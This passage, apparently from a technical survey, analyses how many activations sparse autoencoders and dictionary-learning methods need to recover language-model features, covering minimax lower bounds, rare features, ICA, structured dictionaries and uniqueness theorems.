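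The theorem is almost uninformative for language models for two further reasons. The first term of its formula keeps the bound below 4 × 10⁻⁶ per feature when s = 80, so the bound can rule out only cosines above 0.999998. The second term exceeds the one in Corollary III.2 only when the SNR is below about five in a million. The theorem has the right power of SNR, but the single-feature formula is a much better guide to when that power matters.

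The 1/SNR² penalty also depends on the assumption that strengths average to zero. If strengths are never negative, as in a ReLU autoencoder, a learner who knows when a feature is active can average the activations on those tokens, and for a single feature the error of that average falls as 1/SNR even when the signal is weak. This avoids the 1/SNR² penalty, but in practice the learner doesn't know when each feature is active.

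### Rare features: appearing and being noticed

After N independent activations, a feature with firing rate θ is missing from the sample with probability of about e^(−Nθ). If all p features share this rate, the expected number of missing features is p·e^(−Nθ), which falls to one at

N = (1/θ) log p

The coupon-collector requirement is that every feature must fire at least once in the sample. Jung and colleagues take it from work by Spielman, Wang and Wright, and say it is the only earlier limit they know of that applies to every method. Unlike the other bounds, it holds even without noise. When firing rates differ, the rarest features determine how many activations are needed. A feature that fires with probability θ has a 95% chance of firing at least once in about 3/θ activations.

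Firing once is not much use if the learner can't tell that it happened. The information formula above covers this case as well. Suppose that a feature has strength a on a fraction θ of tokens and zero on the rest, and that the learner knows everything except its direction and when it fires. The best guess x̂ is then a times the probability, given y, that the feature is active. The average of x̂² comes to θa² multiplied by C, where C is the average of that probability over the tokens on which the feature really is active. In other words, the information shrinks by the confidence with which someone who already knew the direction could recognise the feature when it fires. For small tilts the argument from Assouad's lemma goes through with θa²C in place of θa², so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/C. (This is a new derivation, like the per-feature bound itself.)

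C is close to 1 only if

a > σ√(2 log(1/θ))

by a comfortable margin. For a feature that fires once in ten million tokens the threshold is 5.7σ. Well below it, chance peaks in the noise outnumber real firings of the same size, and the information falls with θ² instead of θ. A rare feature therefore has to be stronger than a common one just to be noticed. This threshold depends on the noise being Gaussian far out in its tails. Heavier tails would raise it.

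### An example of language-model size

Suppose m = 2304, as in Gemma-2-2B, and p = 16,384, about the number of latents in one of the autoencoders that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trains on that model. Assume also that s = 80 and SNR = 1. The target cosine is 0.99, which is a squared error of 0.02. If all features are equally strong, a² = 28.8σ² and a ≈ 5.4σ.

The per-feature bound requires

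N ≥ 80/(16 × 0.02 × θ) = 250/θ

so every feature has to fire about 250 times. The average feature fires on one token in 205, which makes the floor 51,000 activations. For a feature that fires once in ten million tokens it is 2.5 billion. Least squares with known codes would need about 4,000 firings, so the true requirement for a learner with that much help lies somewhere between 250 and 4,000.

Corollary III.2 gives a far smaller number, N = 512, where its second term reaches an average squared error of 0.02. Strictly, it doesn't require even that many, because its first term keeps the bound below 0.0125 per feature, which is already under the 0.02 target. With the slack in the packing removed, the same proof gives a valid lower bound on N of about 1,400. The coupon-collector requirement at the average firing rate is about 2,000, so for an average feature it is stricter than the corollary,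 even with the slack removed.

The next table gives the floor for the same target at other SNRs. In the columns headed "must detect", the learner has to work out when the feature fires but still knows all the other features and their strengths.

| SNR | a/σ | Average feature, codes known | Average feature, must detect | Once in ten million, codes known | Once in ten million, must detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
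| 10 | 17 | 5,100 | 5,100 | 250 million | 250 million |
| 1 | 5.4 | 51,000 | 54,000 | 2.5 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 205,000 | 690,000 | 10 billion | 8 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 510,000 | 9 million | 25 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The floor for common features is low. Even at an SNR of 0.1, it is 9 million activations, while the largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues was trained on 40 billion tokens. These floors don't rule out recovering a rare feature of ordinary strength with a run of that size, but they do rule out recovering one that is both rare and weak. The row for SNR = 0.25 also describes a feature with half the usual strength in a model whose overall SNR is 1, because the formula depends on a and σ only through their ratio. If such a feature fires once in ten million tokens, its floor is 80 trillion activations.

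Above an SNR of about 26, the per-feature lower bound for an average feature falls below the coupon-collector requirement, so reducing the noise further can't reduce the number of activations needed.

These numbers apply to highly accurate recovery. The per-feature bound never exceeds 1/16, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.97, so it sets no requirement if a cosine of 0.9 is enough.

### Why the average feature is a poor guide

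The figure of 51,000 would be enough for every feature only if all of them fired equally often. The next table shows how far off it can be when firing rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one token in 15 to one in ten million, which still gives an average of one in 205. For each budget, the table gives the share of features whose floor of 250/θ at SNR = 1 exceeds that budget. The distribution is invented, but the two largest budgets match the ends of the range in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

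| Activations | Rarest feature that meets the floor | Share of features below it |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | one token in 205 | 81% |
| 5 million | one token in 20,000 | 46% |
| 500 million | one token in 2 million | 12% |

At 5 million activations, the 46% of features below the floor account for less than 0.1% of all firings. A method could miss every one of them and still reconstruct activations about as well as if it had found them.

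The bounds themselves predict this gap between reconstruction and recovery. Jung and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that, if the codes are known, the error in predicting Dx is proportional to the squared error of the dictionary. With unequal features, each one's squared error counts in proportion to θ_j a_j², because an error in a feature's direction does damage only when the feature fires. The per-feature bound contains exactly the inverse of this weight. Multiplying the two gives

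(m−1)σ²/(16N)

for every feature that the sample covers well enough, whether rare or common. Over all p features, the floor on the extra prediction error is about p/(16N) times the noise. With 5 million activations that is 0.02% of the noise, and 0.3% for least squares. So limited data can leave many directions inaccurate while hardly affecting the reconstruction error, and a researcher who watches only reconstruction will conclude too early that more activations are pointless.

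### Noise in real activations

Applying these bounds to a language model requires a value for σ². The obvious way to estimate it is from the part of each activation that a trained autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If this residual were independent noise, an autoencoder that explains a fraction v of the variance would imply an SNR of v/(1−v), which is 1 at v = 50%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%.

However, part of the residual comes from the autoencoder's own errors, and a limit on every method can't depend on one method's errors. In the noiseless test by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, treating the unexplained 29% of the variance as noise would give an SNR of 2.4, although the true SNR was infinite. A floor computed from the residual is therefore probably too high when the residual contains features that a better method could find.

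The bounds can also be too low. Suppose a second, unmodelled feature tends to fire together with feature j. Its contribution doesn't cancel when a learner averages over the tokens on which j is active, so the estimate of d_j converges to a mixture of the two directions. More activations only make the estimate of that mixture more precise. The bounds don't account for this error because they assume the noise n is independent of the code x.

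Unequal noise across directions is much less of a problem. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ_n instead of σ²I, the argument from Assouad's lemma still works with a separate tilt for each perpendicular direction, larger where the noise is larger. The numerator (m−1)σ² then becomes at least the total noise variance minus the largest eigenvalue of Σ_n, so the floor with known codes changes little unless a single direction holds most of the noise. However, how easily the learner detects a feature does change, because it depends on the noise along that feature's own direction. A feature that points in a noisy direction can be undetectable even when the overall SNR seems high enough.

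### Tokens from the same text

Activations in running text are also not independent, because a feature's firings tend to cluster. This clustering does not change the bound for a learner who knows the codes, because the bound depends on the expected sum of x_j² over the sample, which is Nθ_j a_j² with or without clustering. The 250/θ floor therefore still holds, provided the noise is independent from token to token.

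A feature's firings are less informative when they cluster in a few documents. If a feature fires 50 times in every document where it occurs, 250 firings come from only five documents. Features for anything else those documents share, such as an author or a subject, fire along with it and are hard to separate from it. Clustering affects the coupon-collector requirement more directly, because the sample must include at least one document where the feature occurs. For a given firing rate, such documents are 50 times rarer than scattered firings would be, so the required number of tokens is roughly 50 times larger.

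Correlated noise could raise or lower the floor. If firings in one document share the same noise, averaging them removes less of it. But a learner may be able to estimate the shared noise from the document's other tokens and subtract it.

How researchers collect activations affects how much this matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the smaller training runs keep a random fraction of each buffer of fresh activations. The run with 5 million activations keeps 1%, so it draws on the same 500 million tokens of text as the full run. Its activations are closer to independent draws than activations from 5 million consecutive tokens would be. A run that stopped after 5 million tokens would cover far fewer documents and might do worse.

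*Minimax Reconstruction Risk of Convolutional Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Singh, Póczos and Ma, 2017) proves upper and lower minimax bounds on reconstruction error for sequential data that need not be independent or stationary, and shows that the method tolerates dependent noise. However, reconstruction error can be small even when the dictionary is wrong. A comparable result for recovering the features of running text would have to deal with the five-document problem.

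### Bounds for sparse autoencoders themselves

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published minimax lower bound specifically for the number of activations a sparse autoencoder needs. Valentin and colleagues come closest by taking the scaling with p and SNR from Jung and colleagues, but they don't insert the constants or compute a sample size for Gemma-2-2B. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions on how often features occur, alone and together, that are sufficient for an autoencoder to recover them, but sufficient conditions can't show that a smaller sample must fail. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* studies which dictionaries minimise the loss, a question that doesn't involve sample size. The convergence theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* doesn't give a convergence rate.

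The general bounds already cover autoencoders, so a bound specific to autoencoders could only be higher. The "must detect" columns assume a learner that perfectly removes all the other features before looking for the missing one. An autoencoder has to detect its features with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, so the other 79 active features add interference to the existing noise. Nobody has yet worked out how many more activations an autoencoder needs because of this interference.

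## How close known methods come to the bounds

The lower bounds in the last section would be of little use if every workable method needed far more activations. Jung and colleagues compare their bound with the number of activations a simple method needs in an easy case.

### Thresholding near the identity

In this case the dictionary is square (p = m) and close to the identity matrix, so feature j points almost exactly along coordinate axis j. Exactly s features are active on each token, all with strength +1 or −1. The method has three steps:

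1. Guess the code of each activation entry by entry: +1 if the entry is above 0.5, −1 if it is below −0.5, and 0 otherwise.
2. For each feature, multiply every activation by the guessed strength, add up the results and divide by Ns/p, the expected number of firings.
3. If the resulting vector is longer than 1, shrink it to length 1.

Theorem III.4 assumes that the true dictionary is within distance r of the identity, with r√s ≤ 1/10 and σ ≤ 0.4. The expected squared error is then at most

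4(p²/N) · [(1−r)²/SNR + 1] + 2p·exp(−0.08pN/σ²)

The 1/SNR term comes from the noise left after averaging. The 1 next to it comes from the other features active on the same tokens, whose random signs cancel only on average. When the SNR is low, the bound is about 4p²/(N·SNR), which depends on p, N and SNR in the same way as the bound in Corollary III.2. The two constants differ by a factor of 6,400, or 64 with the lower bound from Assouad's lemma.

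The last term of the theorem, meant to account for mistakes in step 1, can't be right as printed. With σ = 0.4 and a dictionary equal to the identity, about 21% of the inactive entries cross the threshold. Each false firing pulls the estimate toward the coordinate axis, and more activations don't remove this bias. Adding up the chance of a mistake over all pN entries gives 4p²N·exp(−0.08/σ²) instead, which is small only when σ is small. For p = 1,000 and N = 10 million, σ has to be about 0.05 or less. At σ = 0.05 the SNR is 0.4s, so the low-SNR regime, where the bounds match, allows at most two active features per token.

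The method also starts very close to the answer, because r is the distance for all p features together. With s = 5 and p = 1,000, a learner who ignores the data and always answers with the identity matrix has a squared error of at most 0.002. At an SNR of 1, the theorem guarantees a smaller error only above roughly 4 billion activations, even if thresholding makes no mistakes. There is also no superposition, because p = m. Still, the theorem shows that p²/(N·SNR) is the right rate in at least one setting, so no general lower bound can have a higher power of p.

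### Guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries

For noisy data with more features than dimensions, Jung and colleagues cite two earlier guarantees. With on the order of p³m activations, the classical L1 objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary. With on the order of p² log p activations, a method that clusters activations sharing a feature recovers the dictionary if the codes are extremely sparse and the features nearly perpendicular. Jung and colleagues conclude that clustering is close to optimal because their own bound grows as p². But for a fixed cosine per feature, that bound grows only linearly in p, so the number of activations in the clustering guarantee is about p times the bound.

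Schnass (2015), in *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning*, removes most of this gap for a learner with a good starting point. The method analysed there repeats two steps. For each activation, it selects the s current features with the largest absolute inner products, much as a TopK autoencoder selects its latents. It then replaces each feature with the signed average of the activations that selected it, rescaled to length one. With noise, on the order of (p log p)/ε² activations are enough to bring every feature within distance ε of the truth, whereas an earlier analysis of the same approach required sp³/ε². The total squared error is then at most pε², or about (p² log p)/N, which matches the lower bound at a fixed noise level except for the logarithm.

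The table compares these orders of growth at the values used before: m = 2304, p = 16,384, s = 80 and a target cosine of 0.99, which gives ε² = 0.02. All unknown constants are set to one, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Guarantee | Order of N | At these sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum of the L1 objective | p³m | 10¹⁶ |
| Earlier analysis cited by Schnass | sp³/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Clustering | p² log p | 2.6 billion |
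| Schnass | (p log p)/ε² | 8 million |
| Floor for an average feature at SNR = 1 | 250/θ | 51,000 |

The figure of 8 million comes with conditions. All features must fire equally often, with positive and negative strengths equally likely. Recovery to any desired precision requires s to be at most of order √m, which is 48 here. For s up to about m/log p, or 237, the guarantee still holds, but only down to an error that is a fixed power of 1/p. The starting dictionary must have every feature within a distance of order 1/√(log p) of the truth. (In Schnass's simulations the method tolerated much worse starts, and a variant of it sometimes succeeded from random ones.)

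Finding a good starting point takes the most computation. Clustering methods don't need one, but they compare every pair of activations. With 500 million activations and 16,384 features, that takes about 30,000 times as much arithmetic as one pass of Schnass's method. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) gives a method for nearly perpendicular features whose running time provably grows only as a power of the problem's size (polynomial time). Without noise, the number of samples it needs grows only with log(1/ε). With Gaussian noise, that number grows as a power of 1/ε, which is unavoidable according to the paper.

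Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) analyses two widely used algorithms when features fire at unequal rates. One is an approximate form of the K-SVD method that Valentin and colleagues adapted to Gemma-2-2B. For the other, earlier theory required a start within a distance of order 1/s², which is 0.00016 for s = 80. The new result allows starts several orders of magnitude farther away. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) raises the permitted s from about √m to almost m, given enough samples. However, its guarantee contains a term of order (ps·log⁴m)/m², which limits how overcomplete the dictionary can be. At the sizes in the table this term is about 900, so the guarantee doesn't apply there unless its constant is tiny. *On Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries from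 Incomplete Samples* (2018) proves that learning is possible even when the learner sees only a random fraction ρ of each activation's entries. About ps/ρ⁴ such activations are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if s is at most of order ρ√m.

Without noise, each activation gives m equations and adds s unknown strengths, while the dictionary has about pm unknown entries. Counting equations and unknowns therefore suggests that an ideal learner with unlimited computing time would need N of about pm/(m−s), or 17,000 activations at these sizes. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for a learner that makes the best possible use of a known probability model. The sample size then has to grow only linearly with the size of the dictionary, as long as fewer features are active than there are dimensions. In 2017, Chatterji and Bartlett still described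 the optimal sample complexity as unknown, and they reported that alternating methods seem to fail in experiments once s exceeds about √m.

### Independent component analysis

The disadvantage of using only fast methods is clearest in independent component analysis (ICA), an older relative of dictionary learning. The usual example is a room where several microphones each record a different mixture of the same voices. An observation is y = Ax, where A is an unknown square matrix and the d entries of x, called sources, are independent. Here m = p = d, and there is no noise. The sources need not be sparse, but at most one may be Gaussian, because two Gaussian sources could be rotated into each other without changing the data.

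Auddy and Yuan (2023) prove in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* that N of order d/ε² is necessary and sufficient, where ε is the sine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one. The squared error per direction is then of order d/N, the same as in the lower bound of Jung and colleagues at an SNR of 1. Unlike that bound, this one stays above zero even without noise, because the learner doesn't know the sources and the other sources interfere with estimating each one. But its worst case isn't sparse. Jung and colleagues cite a result that order p log p activations are enough for perfect recovery when the codes are sparse, the dictionary is square and there is no noise.

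Many ICA methods rely on kurtosis. For a quantity with mean zero and variance one, kurtosis is the average of its fourth power minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. If the data are first rescaled to have equal variance in all directions, the true directions are local optima of the kurtosis. A natural method is therefore to choose the direction with the largest kurtosis in the sample. Auddy and Yuan prove that this fails when N is below order d², because the chosen direction is almost perpendicular to all the true ones.

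A typical observation has length √d, so in its own direction it alone contributes (√d)⁴/N = d²/N to the average fourth power. If d²/N is larger than the kurtosis of the real sources, the maximum lies near the direction of a single observation. A better search can't fix this, because the wrong answer scores better on the objective than the right one, as it did with the L1 penalty in the "lion" example.

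The method that reaches d/ε² replaces the sample average with an estimate that extreme observations can't dominate. It needs such estimates for as many as 9^d directions, which for d = 2304 is more than 10²¹⁹⁸. Auddy and Yuan also construct a fast method, which works once N is at least of order d². It combines the fourth moments with random weights into an ordinary matrix, repeats this at least d² times, and keeps the matrix in which one direction stands out most. Starting from that direction, a standard iteration called FastICA converges to a true direction. A random start would not work, because in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to every true direction, and finding a good start by chance takes exponentially many tries.

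Ignoring constants, the fast method therefore needs d² or d/ε² activations, whichever is larger. For d = 2304 and a cosine of 0.99, d² is 5.3 million and the statistical requirement, d/ε², is 116,000, so the fast method needs about 46 times as many activations as the statistical requirement. When ε is below 1/√d, which corresponds to a cosine above 0.9998, d/ε² is larger and the fast method needs no extra activations.

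These figures don't apply directly to sparse features. The theorems assume fixed limits on every source's kurtosis and on a moment of order slightly above eight, and the hidden constants depend on those limits. A feature that fires on one token in 205 with strength +a or −a has a kurtosis of about 200 and, when scaled to variance one, an eighth moment of 8.6 million. By the calculation above, a single data point outweighs such a feature only when there are fewer than about 26,000 activations, rather than 5.3 million. Rare firing makes a source easier to tell from a Gaussian but makes its moments harder to estimate. The theorems also don't cover dictionaries with more features than dimensions.

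### What low-degree evidence proves

Auddy and Yuan give evidence that no fast algorithm can succeed with fewer than d² observations, at least among algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the data. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of data entries it multiplies together, so an entry of the sample covariance matrix has degree 2 and a fourth moment has degree 4. They allow degrees up to a constant times log d, which covers many standard algorithms, including power iteration.

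Their proof again turns estimation into a test. It takes two mixing matrices, P and Q, that differ by 45° in at least one direction, and looks for a polynomial f that can tell them apart. A good f has a large average when Q is true and small values when P is true, so the proof examines the ratio

E_Q[f] / √(E_P[f²])

If N is less than d² divided by a large enough power of log d, this ratio stays below a fixed constant for every polynomial of the allowed degree. An accurate low-degree estimate of A would give a polynomial with a larger ratio, so no such estimate exists.

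This proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only low-degree polynomials, so it doesn't show that every fast algorithm fails. Past results give some reason to expect that they all do. In several well-studied problems, such as finding a sparse direction of high variance, no known fast algorithm works where low-degree polynomials fail. One exception is the problem of finding a hidden subset of bits from random examples, each labeled by whether the bits in the subset have an even sum. Low-degree polynomials can't find the subset, but Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, finds it quickly if the labels contain no errors. The ICA model has no noise either, so a similar exception is harder to dismiss there than for real activations.

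The theorem is also asymptotic. It requires N to be at most a constant times d²/(log d)¹⁰. For d = 2304, (log d)¹⁰ is about 770 million, which is larger than d². With the constant set to one, this limit exceeds d observations only when d is above roughly 3 × 10¹⁵. The tenth power probably comes from the proof technique and not the problem. Still, at the sizes of real networks, the evidence for a d² barrier is that known fast methods fail below it.

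### Structured dictionaries

Shakeri and colleagues give a lower bound for Kronecker-structured dictionaries, which are products of smaller dictionaries. The bound suggests that a dictionary with fewer free parameters can need fewer activations. They also analyse a thresholding method for two factors that are both close to the identity, and conclude that it reaches their bound in some cases.

The conditions of their theorem undermine that conclusion. They require the first factor's squared distance from the identity to be at most p₂/(3N), and the second factor's to be at most p₁/(3N), so the more data the method has, the closer to the answer it must start. Under these conditions, guessing the identity without using the data gives a squared error of at most about (p₁+p₂)²/(3N). The smallest error bound the theorem gives for the thresholding method is 24p₁p₂(p₁+p₂)/N, which is over 2,000 times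 larger when p₁ = p₂ = 64. Their simulations are better evidence that structure helps. With p between 128 and 512, the structured method had a much smaller error than the unstructured one at every size they tried.

Ma, Magner and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding*, ask whether structure in the codes reduces the requirement further. Each of their samples is a matrix, such as traffic speeds by place and time, with one dictionary for its columns and another for its rows. The matrix of codes must be sparse and must also have low rank, which means that it is a product of two thin matrices. Using Fano's inequality, they show that any method needs at least on the order of

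(m₁p₁ + m₂p₂)/log²(p₁p₂)

samples for a fixed accuracy. The bound holds even when the rank is one. In the hard case that proves it, every sample is a single combined feature plus Gaussian noise, so its code already has rank one and restricting the rank rules nothing out. Their upper bound also grows with m₁p₁ + m₂p₂, so the saving comes from having two small dictionaries, and the rank limit can add at most logarithmic factors to it. In their experiments, limiting the rank did reduce the error on new samples. They attribute this to easier optimisation, which would make it a computational gain. Both of their bounds measure reconstruction error on new data, although the lower bound's proof works by identifying the dictionary.

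For language models, the gain from structure is hypothetical until someone identifies a structure that the features actually have.

### Comparisons chosen by an agent

Better access to the features can also lower the requirement. *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback* (Kumar, 2025) studies a learner who sees no activations. An agent who knows the dictionary D picks three codes and reports whether the first code's combination of features is closer to the second's or the third's. The learner then chooses any answer that fits all the comparisons.

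It is enough to consider comparisons of the form "codes u and v produce vectors of equal length", which is a linear equation in the entries of the matrix DᵀD:

uᵀ(DᵀD)u = vᵀ(DᵀD)v

The matrix of inner products between all pairs of features is symmetric and has p(p+1)/2 different entries, so in general about that many comparisons are necessary. If the features span only r dimensions, an agent who can construct any code needs only p − r comparisons to identify the codes that produce the zero vector, and about r(r+1)/2 more for everything else. An agent who can only rescale randomly drawn codes still needs p(p+1)/2 comparisons.

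Kumar tests this with p = 4,096 and r = 512 on the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder trained on ChessGPT, a language model that plays chess. The table gives the correlation between the learned and true matrices of inner products.

| How the agent picks codes | Comparisons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Freely constructed | 134,912 | 0.94 |
| Constructed, at most two active features | 8.4 million | 0.98 |
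| Random sparse codes | 1 million | 0.72 |
| Random sparse codes | 4 million | 0.96 |
| Random sparse codes | 10 million | 0.97 |

Letting the agent choose the codes freely reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 62 and lowers accuracy slightly. But the agent can choose so well only because it already knows the dictionary, so the experiment measures how many comparisons it takes to communicate a dictionary rather than discover one. The learner also recovers only the inner products, which stay the same if all the features rotate together. Kumar concludes that the number of samples needed to recover a dictionary grows at least quadratically, even when the samples are independent draws. This holds for comparisons, each of which provides a single equation. An activation provides m numbers, so the result doesn't contradict methods that need only about p log p activations.

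### Researchers who choose their inputs

A researcher studying a language model has less control than Kumar's agent but more than the learner in the minimax bounds, who only receives N random activations. The per-feature bound still holds when the researcher picks the inputs, provided that Nθ_j a_j², the feature's expected total squared strength in the sample, is replaced by the largest expected total that the chosen inputs can produce.

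At an SNR of 1, recovering a feature that fires on one token in ten million requires at least 2.5 billion random activations. If someone can write text in which the feature fires on one token in ten, the lower bound drops to 2,500.

Fewer than the 250 firings behind both numbers may be enough, because the bound assumes independent noise on every token. If two inputs differ only in whether the feature is present, subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything they share, and a single pair may reveal the feature's direction. In practice, changing the wording alters many features at once, so the difference combines several directions, and separating them takes more pairs.

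Both shortcuts require some idea of what the feature responds to. To find a feature nobody has thought of, researchers still depend on broad samples of text, and the coupon-collector requirement applies to the distribution of that text.

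## When unlimited data does not determine the features

The lower bounds so far all fall toward zero as the number of activations N grows. But some errors never shrink, because two different dictionaries can produce exactly the same distribution of activations.

### The two-point argument

Let D and D′ be two such dictionaries, a distance Δ apart after the best choice of order and signs. As with two triangles that differ by a rotation, no estimate D̂ can be close to both. Its distances to D and to D′ add up to at least Δ, so their squares add up to at least Δ²/2. Because D̂ has the same distribution whichever dictionary is true, one of the two expected errors must be at least half of that:

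max(E‖D̂ − D‖², E‖D̂ − D′‖²) ≥ Δ²/4

The bound does not depend on N, the number of activations. If the two data distributions differ slightly, the right side is multiplied by 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of a sample of N activations in the two cases. The result is Assouad's lemma with a single unknown sign.

### Features that always fire together

Suppose that features 1 and 2 always fire together with equal strength, so that every activation contains only their sum. In three dimensions, compare the pair

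d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0)

with the pair

d₁′ = (½, ½, 0.71), d₂′ = (½, ½, −0.71)

Each pair consists of two perpendicular unit vectors that add up to (1, 1, 0). Each vector in one pair has a cosine of ½ with each vector in the other, so the squared distance between the pairs is 2 however we match them. Every method therefore has an expected squared error of at least 0.5 on one of the pairs.

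If feature 2 always has c times the strength of feature 1, we can rotate both features about the axis d₁ + c·d₂ without changing any activation. In thousands of dimensions, so many rotations are possible that a method has almost no chance of picking the right one. Returning the axis for both features gets closer on average, with a cosine of 0.71 to each feature if they are perpendicular and c = 1. A dictionary that merges the two features into one also fits the data exactly and uses one fewer active feature per token, so we have no reason from the activations to assume two features.

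If the two sometimes fire apart, the data can determine them, but slowly. Assouad's lemma applies again if we tilt the features in opposite directions, which keeps their sum fixed. For large N, the average squared error of the two is at least

(m−2)σ²/(16Nθ_apart a²)

where θ_apart is the share of tokens on which exactly one of them fires. (This is another new derivation.) In the earlier example with an SNR of 1, the floor for a feature that fires on one token in 205 was 51,000 activations. If that feature has a partner, and exactly one of the two fires on only one token in 20,500, the floor rises to 5.1 million.

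### Gaussian codes

Now suppose that all features are active on every token, with independent Gaussian strengths of variance a². The activations are then Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance matrix a²DDᵀ + σ²I fixes the whole distribution. Replace D by DR, where R is any rotation of the p code entries. Since RRᵀ is the identity,

(DR)(DR)ᵀ = DRRᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

and the distribution stays the same. If p = m and the features are perpendicular, the columns of DR are perpendicular and of length one too, so every set of m perpendicular directions fits equally well. For m = 2304, a direction from one randomly chosen set typically has a cosine of only about 0.08 with its closest match in another. The rotated triangle was a small case of the same problem.

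Any method that uses only the covariance matrix fails in this way, whatever the codes are. Higher moments help only if the codes aren't Gaussian. When the features are perpendicular and every strength has variance one, Auddy and Yuan write the kurtosis of the activations along a direction v (with no noise) as

κ(v·y) = Σ_j κ(x_j)(v·d_j)⁴

A feature whose strength is Gaussian has a kurtosis of zero, so it drops out of the sum. ICA can still handle one such feature, because its direction is whatever remains once the others are known. A feature that fires with probability θ and has Gaussian strength when active has a kurtosis of 3/θ − 3, which is zero when θ = 1 and about 612 when θ = 1/205. Sparse firing therefore lets ICA recover the directions even when the active strengths are Gaussian.

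The problem can also affect a small group of features. If two perpendicular features always fire together with independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance, the data determine the plane they span but not the two directions within it. Two training runs could then find the same plane but different directions within it. If the strengths are nonnegative and sometimes close to zero, the activations instead fill a wedge of the plane, and the wedge's edges are the directions of the two features.

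### Uniqueness from enough combinations

Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that noiseless activations determine the dictionary if enough different combinations of features occur. They assume that no activation has two different codes with at most s active features each, which means that any 2s features are linearly independent. A rival dictionary can be any matrix with p columns that reproduces each activation using at most s active columns.

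For s = 1 the proof is short. Each feature fires alone at least once. The rival must reproduce that activation with a single column, so this column is parallel to the feature. Two features can't share a column because they aren't parallel to each other.

For s = 2, suppose that features 1 and 2 fire together on many tokens with varying strengths, so the activations fill a plane. The rival has only finitely many pairs of columns, so with enough activations, one pair must account for two activations that point in different directions. That pair then spans the same plane. Likewise, another pair spans the plane of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet only in the line of feature 1, and Hillar and Sommer prove that the two pairs must share a column, which lies on this line.

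The guarantee requires s + 1 activations with random strengths from every possible set of s features. For the sizes used by Korznikov and colleagues (s = 20 active features out of 3,200), that is about 10⁵³ activations. Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with fewer activations than their theorems require.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer combinations are enough if every feature appears in the same number of them and is the only feature common to all the combinations that contain it. For example, arrange 16,384 features in a 128 × 128 grid and let each row and each column be a combination. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column, so 256 combinations of 128 features are enough. The proof still needs an astronomical number of activations from each combination,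 because the rival dictionary might use a different set of columns for each activation until it has used every possible set.

The theorem also allows noise of bounded size. If a rival reproduces every noiseless activation to within a small enough ε, its columns match the features to within a constant times ε. The rival may have too many columns, as an autoencoder easily might, but the guarantee then covers fewer features. If every feature appears in r of the sets, each extra column can remove r − 1 features from the guarantee. In the grid, r = 2, so with 100 extra columns the guarantee still covers all but 100 features. Another collection in the paper arranges the features in a circle and uses every run of s neighbours as a set, so r = s. With s = 80 and p = 16,384, there is no guarantee beyond 207 extra columns.

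### Restricted isometry and richness

Both theorems fix how many columns of the rival dictionary may be active. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let both this number and the size of the rival dictionary vary. Their result depends on two conditions.

The first is the lower half of restricted isometry. For some γ > 0, every vector v with at most 2s nonzero entries must satisfy

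‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

The difference between two codes with s active features has at most 2s nonzero entries, so two different codes always produce activations at least γ times as far apart as the codes. This condition strengthens Hillar and Sommer's assumption by setting a minimum distance between the activations. Random dictionaries satisfy the condition with high probability once m exceeds a constant times s log(p/s). For s = 80 and p = 16,384, s log(p/s) is about 430, so m = 2304 is large enough if the constant is at most about 5.

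The other condition, richness, requires that for every set of s features, the codes that use only those features do not fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. Two features that always fire in fixed proportion violate this, because their strengths lie on a line. So does any set of s features that never occur together, and at these sizes there are about 10²¹⁸ sets. When s is 2 or more, no finite collection of activations is rich, because each code lies on a line and finitely many lines contain them all. The number of texts that fit into a model's context window is also finite, so richness is an idealisation that no amount of tokens can satisfy exactly.

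Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues applies to any alternative dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and satisfies the lower isometry condition for its own number of active columns, k. If the true codes are rich, k must be at least s, the number of active columns in the true dictionary, regardless of the alternative's size. If k = s and the alternative has p columns, the same number as the true dictionary, then it is the true dictionary with its columns reordered. An alternative with fewer than p columns must have k ≥ 2s.

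Peng and colleagues illustrate the last part with invented words. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

### The matching argument

In the proof for smaller dictionaries, suppose that a rival B has k ≤ 2s − 1. Then every set of s features lies in the span of some set of k columns of B. B has only finitely many such sets of columns, so if none of their spans contained all s features, the codes would fit into finitely many smaller subspaces, which would contradict richness.

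Each feature therefore has a code in B with at most k active columns, and the isometry condition makes this code unique. Link each feature to the columns in its code. We want to assign every feature a linked column of its own, because B then has at least p columns. Hall's theorem guarantees such an assignment if every group of features has links to at least as many columns as it has members. Two facts hold for small groups:

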